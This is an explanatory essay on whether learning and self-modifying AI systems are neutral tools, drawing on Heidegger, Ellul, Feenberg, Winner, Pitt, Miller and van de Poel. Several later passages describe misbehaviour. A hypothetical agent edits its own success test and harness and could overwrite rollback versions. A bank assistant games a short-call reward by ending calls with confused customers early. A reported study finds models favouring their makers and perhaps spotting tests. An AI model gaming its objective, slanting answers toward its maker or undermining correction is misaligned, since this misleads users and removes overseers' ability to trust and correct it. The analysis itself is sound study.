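# Are learning systems that modify their own code neutral tools of their designers?

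## What do the instrumental and substantive views say about technology?

Philosophers have long discussed the common opinion that technology is neutral, which they call the value-neutrality thesis. It holds that artefacts are neither good nor bad in themselves and that only their uses call for moral judgment. A knife, for example, can cut bread or kill a person, and praise or blame belongs to whoever holds it. People have made the same point about guns, cars, atomic physics and computers. Most of the artefacts in this debate stay as their makers left them, but some computer programs learn from data, search for whatever raises a score, and in some cases rewrite parts of their own code. It is an open question whether "neutral tool" still describes them.

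The phrase "neutral tools of their designers" combines three claims. The value claim is that the system carries no values of its own. The dependence claim is that the intentions of the designer and user determine what the system does. The control claim is that the designer and user can redirect or stop the system. People who argue about neutrality often defend one of these claims and assume the other two, but one can be true while another is false.

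The value, dependence and control claims can each fail while the other two hold, as three cases of a thermostat in a block of flats show. In the first, the manufacturer has tuned the thermostat to save fuel even if mornings are cold. The landlord bought it for that reason and any tenant can override it, so people's intentions determine what it does and people remain in control. Only the value claim fails, because a ranking of fuel over comfort is built into the device. In the second, the thermostat has no such tuning, but an electrician has mounted its sensor above a radiator. The flats go cold, which nobody intended, so the dependence claim fails. The control claim still holds because, once someone finds the cause, moving the sensor takes ten minutes. In the third, the landlord sets a well-placed thermostat without the fuel-saving tuning to 25 degrees for a weekend, and the dial jams. The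 device does what the landlord asked and has no ranking built in, but nobody can change the setting until a repairer arrives, so only the control claim fails.

### The instrumental view

The instrumental view extends the point about the knife to all technology, which it treats as a means to ends that people choose. In the lecture *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, Feenberg (2003) describes it as the view that most people in modern societies hold without reflecting on it. His crude example is the American slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people." On this view, a gun serves a bank robber and a police officer equally well, and the difference between them comes from the ends they choose.

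This sharp separation of means from ends is fairly recent. In Feenberg's account, the Greeks thought of a *techne* such as medicine or carpentry as a body of knowledge that included the purpose of the thing made. A carpenter could no more decide the purpose of a house by taste than he could decide the properties of wood. Modern people see purposes as something they choose, and techniques as means available for whatever purpose they have chosen.

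People who agree that technology is neutral can mean different things by "neutral". Feenberg's *Critical Theory of Technology* distinguishes at least four meanings. First, a technology may be neutral between the ends that people pursue with it. Second, it may be neutral between political systems, so that a steam turbine works as well under socialism as under capitalism. Third, it may rest on causal truths that hold everywhere. Fourth, engineers may judge it by the same standard, efficiency, in every country and century. A technology can be neutral in one sense but not another. A turbine that runs equally well in Detroit and Moscow is still useless for most human purposes, so it is neutral between political systems but not between ends. The first meaning is the core of the view, and the others mostly support it.

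If efficiency is the only standard for technology, policy arguments treat every other value as a trade-off against it. A society may refuse a reproductive technology for religious reasons or put filters on its chimneys, but it loses output by doing so. As Feenberg summarizes the instrumental view, other values can limit technology but cannot transform it. Debates on "safety versus productivity" rely on this view, usually without anyone naming it.

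Much of the instrumental view's appeal is moral. If tools are neutral, people choose the ends and bear the blame. A driver who runs someone over cannot plead that the car made the decision, and a government that builds a surveillance system cannot claim that progress required it. Holding people responsible in this way is useful, and one could want to keep doing so even after rejecting the philosophy behind it. But a manufacturer can use the same reasoning to blame customers for every harm its products cause.

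Efficiency is a weak point for the instrumental view because it looks like a value. Instrumentalists answer that efficiency is only a formal value, which can serve many different ideas of a good life, whereas a substantive value commits people to one particular idea. Feenberg explains the difference by comparing money with religion. Money can buy prayer books or roulette chips and fits into almost any way of living, but followers of a religion are expected to prefer one way of living and give up others. The two views disagree about whether technology is more like money or more like religion.

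### Heidegger: technology as a way of seeing

On the substantive view, technology resembles religion because it imposes its own values, including efficiency and power, whatever its users intend. A society that adopts technology therefore changes its way of life, even if nobody meant it to. Feenberg uses fast food as an example. A defender of neutrality sees a cheap, nourishing meal without social complications. A critic replies that this description already reduces eating to taking in calories, and so leaves out the family dinner, which used to be the point of eating, before anyone has compared the two.

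The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* dates the two classic sources of the substantive view, Martin Heidegger's essay on technology and the French original of Jacques Ellul's book, to 1954. It also says that the critics of technology in that period came overwhelmingly from the humanities and social sciences and had little or no first-hand knowledge of engineering, which is worth remembering when they generalise.

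In *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger accepts the instrumental view's description of technology as a means to an end and a human activity. He considers it correct for jet aircraft and power stations as well as sawmills. But he argues that a correct description can leave out what matters most about a thing, and he looks for what this one leaves out by asking what a means is.

Heidegger argues that instrumentality depends on causation, because a means is something that brings about an effect. Modern people picture a cause as a push that produces a result, but he claims that the Greeks pictured it as whatever a thing owes its existence to. A silver chalice owes its existence to the silver, the shape of a chalice, the rite it is needed for, and the smith who considers the other three and brings them together. These four let something appear that was not there before. Making is therefore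 a kind of revealing, because it brings things into view as the things they are. Since technology is a kind of making, it is also a way of revealing.

Heidegger thinks that pottery and modern technology both reveal things, but that modern technology does so through a demand on nature for energy that people can extract and store. An old windmill turns when the wind blows and stores nothing, while a mining district appears to those who work it as a deposit. A wooden bridge joined the banks of the Rhine for centuries without changing what the river was, but a hydroelectric plant makes the river a supplier of water pressure. An airliner on the runway appears as available transport. Heidegger calls things revealed in this way "standing-reserve", meaning stock on call for further use, and he calls this way of revealing "Enframing" (*Gestell*). He thinks it extends to people too, and points to the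 phrase "human resources" and to a forester who walks the same path as his grandfather but now works, knowingly or not, for the paper industry.

For Heidegger, the danger is that people might come to see everything as stock and lose the ability to see it any other way. He finds nothing demonic in the devices and rejects the story of machines taking over. He adds that the desire to master technology grows more urgent as technology threatens to slip from human control, and that this desire belongs to the same outlook that sees everything as stock. In his terms, proposing better management as the cure still treats the world as something to manage.

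Some of Heidegger's account is persuasive as description, but the argument has gaps. The step from "making reveals" to "modern making reveals everything as stock" rests on contrasts between older and modern technology that are less sharp than they look, since medieval millers also dammed streams and kept water in ponds until they needed it. The position is also hard to test. In *The Turning*, Heidegger (1977) holds that technology seems "time and time again" to be a means in human hands because Enframing disguises its own danger. If so, evidence for the instrumental view can be explained as an effect of that disguise, and it is not clear what could count against him.

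### Ellul: technique that feeds on itself

Ellul's *The Technological Society* offers something closer to a social theory. Ellul was less interested in machines than in what he called technique, which includes office procedure, propaganda, police work and teaching methods as well as engines. The International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique* quotes his definition from the preface: "the totality of methods, rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity, for a given stage of development.

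Ellul first claims that technique selects itself. Once people have measured the results of two methods, they have no more choice between them than they have about whether 4 is larger than 3. In his view, when a new surgical operation becomes feasible, surgeons perform it without deliberating. The person who seems to be choosing "the one best way" only registers the result, and a machine could do the same.

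But the comparison with 3 and 4 leaves out that the best method depends on what people have decided to measure. Ellul partly admits this when he discusses industrialists who first concentrated their factories and later dispersed them, because dispersal looked better from another point of view. He counts this as one more improvement of method, but adopting that point of view was a choice, and probably the one that mattered.

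Ellul's second claim is that technique grows by itself, which he calls self-augmentation. His first law is that technical progress is irreversible within a given civilisation, and his second is that it tends to advance by geometric rather than arithmetic progression. The reason for the second law is that techniques can be combined. Ten techniques give 45 possible pairs and twenty give 190, and if one counts combinations of every size, each new technique doubles the total. Most combinations are worthless, so this is an upper limit on opportunities, not a forecast of inventions. Growth also comes, without anyone planning it, from fixing problems that earlier techniques cause. Ellul describes households that install waste-disposal units in their kitchen sinks. The waste pollutes the rivers, so engineers must find a way to purify the water, and then a way to get enough oxygen into the rivers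 for the bacteria that do the purifying.

Self-augmentation in this sense is a property of the whole body of methods. Thousands of engineers, clerks and workers with suggestion boxes each make a small improvement. Ellul also discusses individual machines that correct themselves. He quotes Pierre de Latil, a writer on early automatic machines, to describe devices with a built-in purpose, such as an automatic pilot that corrects deviations from its course. Some technicians of the time hoped that such machines would help people master their technical surroundings. Ellul dismissed the machines as techniques of the second degree "and nothing more", and he thought it vanity to suppose that anyone could check or guide the process as a whole.

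Ellul also answers the knife argument, using the example of a car that a driver can take on a trip or use to kill the neighbours. He says the killing "is not a use; it is a crime." In his view, technique contains its own way of being used, which is the efficient way, and people can either follow it or not use the technique at all. This is the weakest part of the book. A car kills people quite efficiently, and Ellul excludes that use only by defining "use" as the intended function. His better argument is about police methods. A force that wants to be certain of catching criminals has a reason to watch everyone, so the technique spreads past its original target without any official deciding on tyranny. This is a claim about incentives, which one can check case by case. His larger forecasts have been less accurate. He expected technical progress to crush capitalism because firms could not replace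 machines as fast as inventors improved them, and some seventy years later that has not happened.

### Feenberg's two questions

Feenberg distinguishes four positions on technology by asking whether it is neutral and whether people control it. Technology is neutral in this sense if means and ends are completely separate. People control it if they can decide the next step in its development according to their own intentions.

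| | People do not control its development | People control its development |
|---|---|---|
| Technology is neutral | Determinism | Instrumental view |
| Technology carries values | Substantive view | Critical theory |

Determinists agree with instrumentalists that technology serves universal human needs and favours no particular way of life, but they also believe, as substantivists do, that it advances by its own logic and that societies have to adapt. Feenberg counts Marx and the modernisation theorists of the decades after the Second World War as determinists. Their position is generally optimistic, but without the assumption that the needs being served are good, it becomes Ellul's.

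Heidegger doesn't quite fit the substantive view. Feenberg calls him a fatalist, and his late remark that only a god can save us supports the charge. In the essay itself, however, Heidegger describes Enframing as "never a fate that compels", and he allows that people who come to understand technology could have a free relation to it. He denies that they could achieve this by managing technology better.

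Feenberg tests the claim that technology is neutral against two historical cases. Japan imported Western machinery in the late nineteenth century on the theory that Western means would serve Eastern goals, and the Soviet Union imported it to build communism. If technology were neutral, both should have been able to keep their goals, and Feenberg judges that neither did. An instrumentalist can reply that nothing forced them to change, because ordinary people preferred prosperity to tradition or ideology once they could have it. Feenberg answers that if every society that adopts modern technology will end up preferring the same things, the instrumentalist is predicting the same outcome as Ellul and only likes it more. Two cases are weak evidence for a law of history, particularly when Japan's ended with defeat in a world war, and Feenberg himself says in his later lecture that it remains disputed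 how much of its distinctiveness Japan has kept. Still, the exchange shows that the two views can be closer than they appear. Feenberg thinks both leave people with a choice between accepting technology as it is and doing without it.

With his own critical theory, in the fourth box, Feenberg tries to avoid that choice. He argues that values enter technology through the particular designs that particular groups make. Engineers can plan production around an assembly line or around work teams, and they can design computers to tighten supervision or to widen communication. He compares efficiency to a picture frame, because every painting in the museum has one but the frame does not determine the painting. People can therefore control technology, but at a higher level than the individual user's. The person holding a gun decides where to point it, while a legislature decides whether to have an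 armed society. Feenberg wants more decisions of the second kind, made democratically. He admits that this hope is problematic and that elections between devices would be absurd, but he is encouraged by the example of email, which skilled users introduced to the internet although its planners had not provided for it.

Feenberg's questions match two of the three claims in "neutral tool" fairly well. The question of neutrality is the value claim. The question of control is related to the control claim but broader, because Feenberg means the course of technology as a whole, while the control claim concerns one system and the people in charge of it. A landlord may be able to switch off a thermostat but not to influence the future of heating. Neither question covers the dependence claim. For hammers, a separate question is hardly necessary, because if a hammer is neutral and a competent person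 swings it, it does what that person intends, barring accidents.

Later work gives that missing question more attention. In *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society*, Van de Poel reports that since roughly the 1980s professional philosophers have largely abandoned the picture of technology as an autonomous force, although it survives in popular talk about genies and bottles. Most now treat technologies as human products that people can shape by design. Van de Poel thinks this goes too far the other way. He favours a third perspective, on which technology and society develop together, neither determines the other, and new technologies have consequences that no one intended or could have foreseen. He cites a dilemma that David Collingridge formulated in 1980. People can still change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what it will do,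 and by the time they know, too much depends on it. In that dilemma the dependence claim fails first, which then weakens the control claim.

### What learning and self-modification mean

Applying these views to programs that change themselves requires a few technical ideas. A junk-mail filter can illustrate most of them.

Suppose the filter gives each message a score. It adds 2 points for every link, subtracts 5 if the sender is in the user's address book, and moves any message that scores above 3 to the junk folder. The numbers 2 and 5 are *weights*, adjustable numbers that set how much each feature counts. The instructions to count the links, add up the points and compare the total with 3 are *code*, which a programmer wrote. In a *learning system*, the code also includes a procedure that adjusts the weights using examples, so the programmer does not pick them. If the user moves a message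 with two links out of the junk folder, the procedure slightly lowers the weight on links, and the next such message scores a little less. After a few thousand corrections, the filter works well with weights that nobody chose. Large language models, the programs behind current chatbots, follow the same principle with billions of weights, and nobody can tell what a given weight is for by looking at it.

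The procedure adjusts the system to improve its *specified objective*, which is a score, reward or test. For the filter, this might be the share of messages on which its sorting agrees with the user's clicks. The *intended goal* is what the designer wanted that objective to stand for, presumably that people see the mail they want and are spared the rest. The two can differ. A user who never opens the junk folder never moves anything out of it, so a filter that hides messages from the bank can still get a perfect score. Similarly, the thermostat with its sensor above the radiator kept one spot on the wall at the right temperature, although the tenants wanted a warm flat.

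A language model by itself only produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps, by surrounding it with a *harness* of code, instructions, memory and tools. *Self-modification* is a change that a system makes to its own weights, code, memory, tools or objective and that persists into later tasks. An agent that tries a different approach halfway through a job but does not retain it afterwards has adapted without modifying itself. A company retraining its model before a release does not count either, because the company makes the change. An email filter that keeps learning in the user's mailbox is a modest case of self-modification.

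An agent that fixes bugs for a software firm can change itself in more places. It may write a note into a file that it reads at the start of every later job, which alters its memory. It may write a small search program and keep it as a new tool. If the firm has given it access to its own harness, it may edit the code there, such as the rule for how often to retry a failed repair. It may start a round of training on examples of its own successful work, which changes its weights. It may also edit the test that determines whether a bug counts as fixed, which changes its objective. Some of these changes can cause much more trouble than others. An engineer can read and delete a note in a minute but can't read new weights that way, and a change to the test alters what counts as success for every later change.

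### A hard case for both views

The junk filter fits the instrumental view easily, because people wrote it, people chose the score, and anyone can uninstall it. The bug-fixing agent is a harder case. Someone can answer for a knife partly because it will be the same knife tomorrow. After several hundred of the agent's own edits, the firm that owns it may be running a harness that no employee has read in full. If the agent then does damage, the owner can truthfully say that nobody intended it. Some philosophers suspect a responsibility gap in such cases, meaning a harm for which nobody seems to meet the usual conditions of responsibility. An instrumentalist can still reply that an employee wrote the original objective and that the firm could have withheld write access to the harness. But it is now harder to infer that the agent does what people meant from the fact that they made it for a purpose,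 because the agent now running is partly a product of its own earlier operation.

The substantive view fits these systems only in part. They use technical methods to improve their own methods, judged by a score, while a person reads the log, a role close to that of the recording device Ellul predicted. But Ellul described the growth of technique as a whole, which passed through many human hands, whereas the agent edits a single system with an identifiable owner and location. Human choice also affects how such a system develops. Two firms can run the same model in the same harness, but if an employee at one types in the objective of repairing security holes and an employee at the other types in the objective of exploiting them, the systems will develop in different directions. A theory on which all technology realises the same few values does little to explain that difference. Heidegger's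 essay is also hard to apply. It calls an airliner on the runway "completely unautonomous" because the machine has its standing only from the ordering in which people have placed it, but Heidegger did not have in mind a machine that could rewrite some of its own instructions.

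## Can an artefact carry values that its user did not choose?

If bridges and benches carry values, then the value claim was false long before anyone wrote a program that could edit itself. Philosophers have argued for more than forty years about whether artefacts carry values, mostly using physical structures as examples. Their favourite is a set of low bridges on Long Island.

### The Long Island bridges

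Winner (1980) argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that people can judge machines and structures by the forms of power and authority built into them, as well as by their efficiency and side effects. His best-known example concerns Robert Moses, who built roads, parks and bridges in New York from the 1920s to the 1970s. Some two hundred overpasses on Long Island are unusually low. According to Winner, Moses specified that height to discourage buses from using his parkways. Poor and Black New Yorkers, who depended on buses, could not easily reach the beaches that people with cars could drive to. Winner took his evidence from Robert Caro's biography of Moses.

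A driver who passes under a bridge too low for buses did not choose its design and will probably never notice its height. The bridge blocks buses whatever the driver thinks of them.

In 1999 the sociologist Bernward Joerges re-examined the story and concluded that it was wrong. He accepted that Moses was undemocratic and a racist, but he found that parkways across the country had low bridges. American engineers told him that commercial traffic had no access to the parkways and that higher bridges would have cost a great deal. Winner did not give up the story. In his preface to the second edition of *The Whale and the Reactor*, he cites Lee Koppelman, an associate of Moses, who recalled that the low clearance was deliberate. One man's recollection is weak evidence about two hundred bridges, but Joerges's explanations don't rule out that Moses also welcomed the effect.

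Philosophers can leave this dispute to historians. As Heyndels (2023) points out in *Technology and Neutrality*, defenders of neutrality usually claim that artefacts *cannot* embody moral values, so a single possible counterexample would refute their claim, even if nobody had ever built it. Someone could certainly build a low bridge to keep buses out. But if Joerges is right, the story can't show that such artefacts are common.

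### Where is the value?

The philosopher Joseph Pitt published the fullest recent defence of neutrality, "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill", in 2014. He defines a value as a person's or group's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates them to act. *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts* (Costa and Andrade, 2024) sets out his arguments in detail.

Pitt argues that if artefacts had values, any artefact would have too many. Many people make decisions while it is being built, and its users bring their own values. The president of Virginia Tech may value the football stadium for its prestige, a player may see it as a step towards a professional career, and someone else may think it has no place at a university. People can admire how an F-16 fighter handles and still hate war. Pitt thinks it would be arbitrary to single out one of these attitudes as the value that the stadium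 or the aircraft embodies.

Pitt also asks where the value is supposed to be. Even if Moses did want to keep Black people away from the beaches, the blueprint of an overpass gives its height above the road alongside other numbers, such as the depth of the roadbed, and nothing marks one of them as racist. In the finished structure Pitt finds bricks, stones and pavement, and he asks of the values, "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?" Moses may have had racist intentions, but these were his own states of mind, and Pitt sees no reason to place them in the bridge as well.

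Pitt has a fallback in case this argument fails. He agrees that every human decision involves values. Engineers considering a cheaper way to cast a concrete ceiling must decide how certain they need to be that it is safe, and their answer depends on how they weigh safety against cost. But if calling the ceiling value-laden means only this, Pitt says, the claim is trivial, because it just repeats that people have values.

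Much of Pitt's argument depends on his definition of a value. He says that he would win by default if he simply stipulated that artefacts cannot have values. Costa and Andrade reply that his definition comes close to doing so, because it makes a value an endorsement that motivates action, which is a state of mind, and a bridge has no mind. Their objection seems sound, but it does not answer Pitt's challenge, and his critics still need to explain how one would find a value in an object.

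In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), Miller defines a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, which leaves open whether a value has to be in a mind. He proposes that an artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification. For example, some city benches have high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down. Miller identifies the value by asking why the bars are there. A manufacturer might reply that they help older people to stand up, and the result of the test would then depend on whether that justification is reasonable.

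The test works better where no innocent explanation is available. Miller uses Eric Katz's study of the Nazi death camps, where the furnaces had more chambers than ordinary cremation furnaces so that they could burn more bodies in less time. They also did not keep the ashes of different people apart, and a furnace with this design makes no sense for funerals.

Miller's test also gives an investigator a principled way to tell the two numbers in the blueprint apart if the clearance has no engineering reason, since the depth of the roadbed has one. But the Long Island case then depends on history after all. If low bridges were cheaper and the parkways had no buses to let through, the height has another reasonable justification and the bridges fail the test. Miller avoids this difficulty by assuming for the sake of argument that Winner's account is true.

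Miller answers the charge of triviality by pointing to how long artefacts last. Moses built at a time when racial segregation was widespread in the United States. Law and opinion have since changed a great deal, but the bridges are still as low as they were. A city council can repeal a rule against buses in an afternoon, whereas it would need years and a large budget to raise two hundred bridges. The builders of the New York subway could have made it accessible to disabled people at the start, but doing so now would mean digging up much of it again. Software lasts too. In 2016 the American nuclear arsenal still depended on computers from the 1970s that used eight-inch floppy disks, and the people who write such systems have often left by the time anyone wants to replace them. A decision built into a structure can therefore keep affecting people after everyone who made it has changed their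 mind or died.

### What a list of bricks leaves out

Heyndels agrees with Miller that technology can carry values, but he thinks some of Miller's arguments fail to refute the neutrality view. Miller observes that the values in benches and bridges often go unnoticed. Heyndels replies that this makes them hard but not impossible to identify, and that Pitt could accept the difficulty. Miller also says a danger sign conveys safety partly through its shape and reflective surface. A defender of neutrality can agree that the message needs metal and paint, and still hold that these materials are neutral with respect to it.

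Heyndels rejects Pitt's description of the bridge because a list of bricks, stones and pavement leaves out that the thing is a bridge. A hammer can be bad and a car can malfunction, but nobody can tell this from mass and shape without knowing what the object is for. Heyndels understands an artefact as something people made intentionally to do a job, so a description that omits function and intention describes only a physical object.

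Once a thing's function counts as part of its description, finding that function is ordinary research. Biologists work out what hearts are for, and historians study letters, budgets and rival explanations to work out why an official wanted a low bridge. Heyndels counts the argument between Winner and Joerges as such research. The two disagree about the official's reasons, but both assume that evidence can settle the question.

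His account also covers functions that nobody intended. Some functions explain why an artefact exists or why people keep it, and others are what the artefact contributes to a larger system.

| | Intended | Not intended |
|---|---|---|
| Explains why the artefact exists or survives | A sea dike protects people from floods | A totem pole strengthens a tribe's sense of identity |
| Contributes to a larger system | The dike works with pumps and canals to control water | A camera that fails to track dark-skinned faces adds to racial inequality |

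In a 2009 video, an HP camera followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's. Miller thinks the fault revealed the makers' tacit judgment about which users mattered. On Heyndels's account, the camera goes against fairness because of what it contributes to, even if its makers meant well.

A defender of neutrality can still say that the camera contains only the function, and that people supply the judgment that it is unfair. Heyndels would partly agree. He holds that the values in artefacts ultimately come from what people intended or culpably failed to notice, and that people remain the proper targets of blame. The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear, since both trace the value to people and disagree about whether it is also in the object. That question matters little to a passenger whose bus cannot fit under one of Moses's bridges, because she did not choose the clearance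 and her own good intentions cannot change it.

So if the value claim means that a thing can never have somebody's ranking of outcomes built into it, the claim is false for at least some ordinary artefacts. In Winner's account, the bridges served their designer, Moses, exactly as he wanted because they were not neutral.

### Harm without a bad intention

The philosopher David Morrow looks for bias in technology that does not depend on a designer's plan. John Danaher discusses his argument in a 2017 essay for IEET, a think tank on the ethics of new technology. Roughly, Morrow calls a technology neutral if its bad effects always come from people's vicious preferences or from their ignorance. He argues that technology changes behaviour by making options easier or harder to choose. A woman who lives three hours from New York may settle for her local theatre because going to a Broadway show takes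 nine hours. If a fast train cuts that to five, she goes to Broadway instead.

Nothing is wrong with that trip, but the same mechanism can do harm when many people respond to it. It is hard to catch too many fish with a rod. Industrial equipment makes a large catch easy, so each crew has a reason to take more, and the stock may collapse even though no crew wanted it to. Morrow says that the preferences behind this are ordinary, so the users cannot be wholly at fault. Danaher is less sure, because someone who keeps fishing while knowing that the stock is failing deserves some blame. He also notes that making an option easier can improve behaviour, for instance when better monitoring helps a community enforce a fishing quota.

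Morrow shows that a technology can push people in a direction nobody chose. It is less clear that such a technology carries values. Fishing equipment makes overfishing easier, but it would be odd to say that a trawler values depleted fish stocks over healthy ones.

### Intended, embodied and realised values

Van de Poel distinguishes three kinds of value. The *intended* value is what the designers wanted the artefact to serve. The *realised* value is what results when people use it. The *embodied* value is one that the artefact's proper use promotes, and does so because somebody designed it to.

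A sea dike meets both conditions for safety. A bread knife can kill, but its maker designed it to cut bread, so it does not embody killing. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being because it does not help patients, however much its designers cared about them. A single accident with a self-driving car is a realised harm, but it may be weak evidence about the design, since the driver may have misused the car or the circumstances may have been highly unusual.

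Van de Poel's account requires intention, so a recommender system, a program that picks what people see next on a website, does not embody untruth if it steadily shows them falsehoods although its designers only wanted to serve customers. He prefers to say that it fails to embody the opposite value, and that the designers have a duty to redesign it once the harm is systematic. Some philosophers would drop the requirement of intention, but van de Poel keeps it because otherwise every possible misuse would count towards an artefact's values, and the bread knife would embody murder. He and Heyndels would therefore describe the HP camera differently but ask its makers to do the same thing about it.

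In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel (2023) argues that AI systems differ from older technology because they can act without human interference, sense their surroundings and adapt to them. An adaptive system can therefore *disembody* a value that its designers built in, by changing itself until its normal operation no longer promotes that value.

Suppose a bank designs a telephone assistant to be patient with confused customers, but lets it keep learning from a score that rewards short calls. At first it explains everything twice. After some months it ends calls with confused customers early, because this improves its score. The assistant is no longer patient, although the bank still wants it to be and no employee made the change. Researchers have measured drift in agents that revise themselves.

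An adaptive system can lose its designer's values while the designer and everyone else still hold them. This is the reverse of Miller's point about durability. If Winner is right, the Long Island bridges preserve their designer's values even after society has abandoned them.

More careful design would help, but van de Poel doubts that it would be enough to prevent unintended consequences. Some come from carelessness, but others come from ignorance that no reasonable amount of care would have prevented, or arise because the outcome depends on events that have not happened yet. He thinks adaptive systems are especially prone to the last two causes. One proposal, known as machine ethics, is to give the system its own moral reasoning so that it limits its own behaviour. Van de Poel objects that nobody is close to knowing how to do this, and that more complicated systems tend to have more unexpected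 effects.

Van de Poel instead proposes *meta-values*, which constrain how a system may change rather than what it does in a particular case. His candidates include reversibility, transparency and accountability. The bank could store earlier versions of its assistant so that it can restore one, and keep records that show how and why the assistant became impatient. Meta-values are meant to keep the system correctable when a bad consequence occurs, though Van de Poel accepts that they will not prevent every one.

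He adds that designers must build in the meta-values so that the system cannot alter them. This condition is hard to meet when an agent has write access to its own harness, because the stored versions are of little use if the agent can also overwrite them.

Van de Poel holds that only people can embed values, because machines have no intentions. On this account, an agent that rewrites its own code could lose an embodied value but never gain one, however consistently it came to favour some outcome. This follows from his definition of embodied value, but it leaves no good term for a stable tendency that nobody intended.

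### Do AI models favour the companies that made them?

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) looked for a leaning of this kind by testing whether language models play down controversies about their own makers. Finke and Casper registered their hypotheses and methods before running the main test.

The researchers collected 206 negative news stories about seven companies: Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta. Most came from an automated search of the New York Times and the technology forum Hacker News over two years, and outside experts suggested others. The researchers presented the stories to 21 models, three from each company, using 25 prompts. One prompt asked for a summary, another asked whether the user should boycott the company, and a third asked whether the story reflected badly on its chief executive. Other language models graded each answer from 1 to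 5 on tone, content and completeness, without being told which model had written it.

Some models are lenient towards every company and some stories are worse than others, so a simple average would mislead. Finke and Casper adjusted for the model, the story, the prompt and the grader to estimate how much more favourable a company's models were towards that company. They call this measure partiality. It would be 1 if the models were entirely favourable to their own company and entirely unfavourable to the rest, 0 if they treated their own company like any other, and −1 if they were as hard as possible on their own.

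xAI's models scored 0.148, DeepSeek's 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. If these models had no such leaning, chance would produce a result like any of the four less than once in 100,000 attempts. The scores for Alibaba, Meta and Google were close to zero. On the graders' scale, xAI's score is roughly six tenths of a point and OpenAI's about a seventh. A user could not notice either from a single answer.

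The result barely changed when the study allowed for what each model could have known when its training data ended, and the graders showed no measurable bias towards their own makers. However, the study had few stories about Alibaba and DeepSeek, and some models may have recognised that they were being tested. At all four companies with a clear leaning, the newest model had the lowest score or tied for it. Companies may be correcting the problem, or newer models may be better at spotting tests. But this is weak evidence of a trend, because the gap to the next model was 0.001 or less at OpenAI and xAI.

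The Anthropic models show how hard such a leaning is to interpret. A keyword search for doubts about whether a story was real matched 22 per cent of their answers on stories about Anthropic and 9 per cent of those on stories about other companies. Yet two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, were the only models in the study that sometimes told the user who had made them and advised the user to allow for that.

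Finke and Casper acknowledge that the study cannot tell an intended leaning from an unintended one. They describe three explanations, more than one of which could be true. A company may have trained or instructed its models to protect its reputation. Anthropic's published guidance for Claude contains a hint of this, since it lists harm to Anthropic's reputation among the things Claude should be careful about, although the passage concerns harm from Claude's own actions. A company may also have produced the leaning by accident, for example by training on text in which employees speak well of their employer. Or a model may have developed the aim of protecting its maker on its own, perhaps to preserve itself. All three would produce the same flattering answers, and the experiment measured only answers. To tell them apart, researchers would need evidence about how the companies train their models,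 which Finke and Casper invite the companies to publish.

The origin matters less for the value claim. DeepSeek's models had the second-highest partiality of the seven companies, although DeepSeek writes in its account of them that "the technology itself is neutral". A user who asks for a summary did not choose this partiality. By Miller's definition it involves a value, since it ranks one company's reputation above another's, and Heyndels could count it as a harmful function whether or not anyone intended it. Van de Poel would first want to know whether somebody designed it.

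The origin of the leaning matters for the dependence claim. If a company wanted the leaning, the model is doing what its designer intended, and the user has in effect been using someone else's tool. If the leaning arose by accident, neither the user's intentions nor the designer's determined what the model does. The third explanation would be stranger, because the preference would belong to the model.

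### What would agency have to mean?

Danaher thinks a technology that developed preferences and values of its own and acted on them would be the obvious exception to neutrality. For most of history, he argues, a human being had to conceive, make and use a technology before it could affect the world, so there was always a person to share in the praise or blame. A technology that acted on its own values would change that. In an essay published by IEET in 2017, he judged that machines had almost reached this point.

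Whether learning systems have agency depends on how much the term requires. If it only means acting on the surroundings to reach a set state, a thermostat has it, but this doesn't undermine the neutrality claim because the landlord picks the temperature. Van de Poel reserves moral agency for beings with consciousness, free will and intentions, and he doubts that machines will have these in the foreseeable future, if ever. On his definition, the exception would hold in principle but would be unlikely to apply to any machine soon.

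That standard seems too high for Danaher's argument. He makes an exception because human preferences would no longer account for what the technology does, and this could happen with a system that feels nothing. It would be enough if the system ranked outcomes consistently across tasks, acted to bring about the ones it ranked higher, and had a ranking that neither its designer nor its user had chosen. Suppose the bug-fixing agent, after many edits to its own harness, prefers quick repairs to safe ones, and still does so in new projects although the firm has instructed it to prioritise safety. It would meet all three conditions, and nobody would have to decide whether it is conscious.

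Causing a preference is different from choosing it. An instrumentalist will answer that people caused the resulting ranking by setting the objective and the permissions, but that doesn't show they chose it. Parents shape a child's tastes in many ways without picking them, and they don't usually claim the tastes as their own.

Pitt's definition of a value as an endorsement that motivates action is awkward for him here. It implies that bridges have no values, because a bridge endorses nothing, but a program could have values if it could endorse an outcome. Unlike bridges, programs raise the hard question in the philosophy of mind of whether a stable ranking that guides behaviour amounts to an endorsement.

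Researchers could look for some evidence in language models. A company could train a model to speak impartially about the company, then check whether the old leaning returns in contexts that suggest the model is not being tested. If it did, the third explanation would become more plausible, although the training might simply have failed. Finke and Casper did not run such an experiment.

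## How does a system rewrite its own code, and what stays fixed?

The bug-fixing agent in the earlier sections is invented, but researchers have built programs that do much of what it does. Each can edit only some of its own parts, and somebody decided which. That decision matters for the dependence claim because designers can hold such a system to their intentions through the parts it cannot rewrite. They can also do so through a test that its rewrites have to pass.

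### The Gödel machine

The most radical design, which remains theoretical, is a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. Schmidhuber (2003) described it in *Gödel Machines* and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a mathematical formula can refer to itself.

The machine starts with two routines. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs. It works from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own starting code, whatever its designer knows about the environment, and the goal. The goal takes the form of a *utility function*, a formula that assigns a number to each situation. In Schmidhuber's main example, the number is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

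u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the state of the machine, including its code; Env is the state of its environment; r is the reward at each time step; T is the last step; and E is the expected value.

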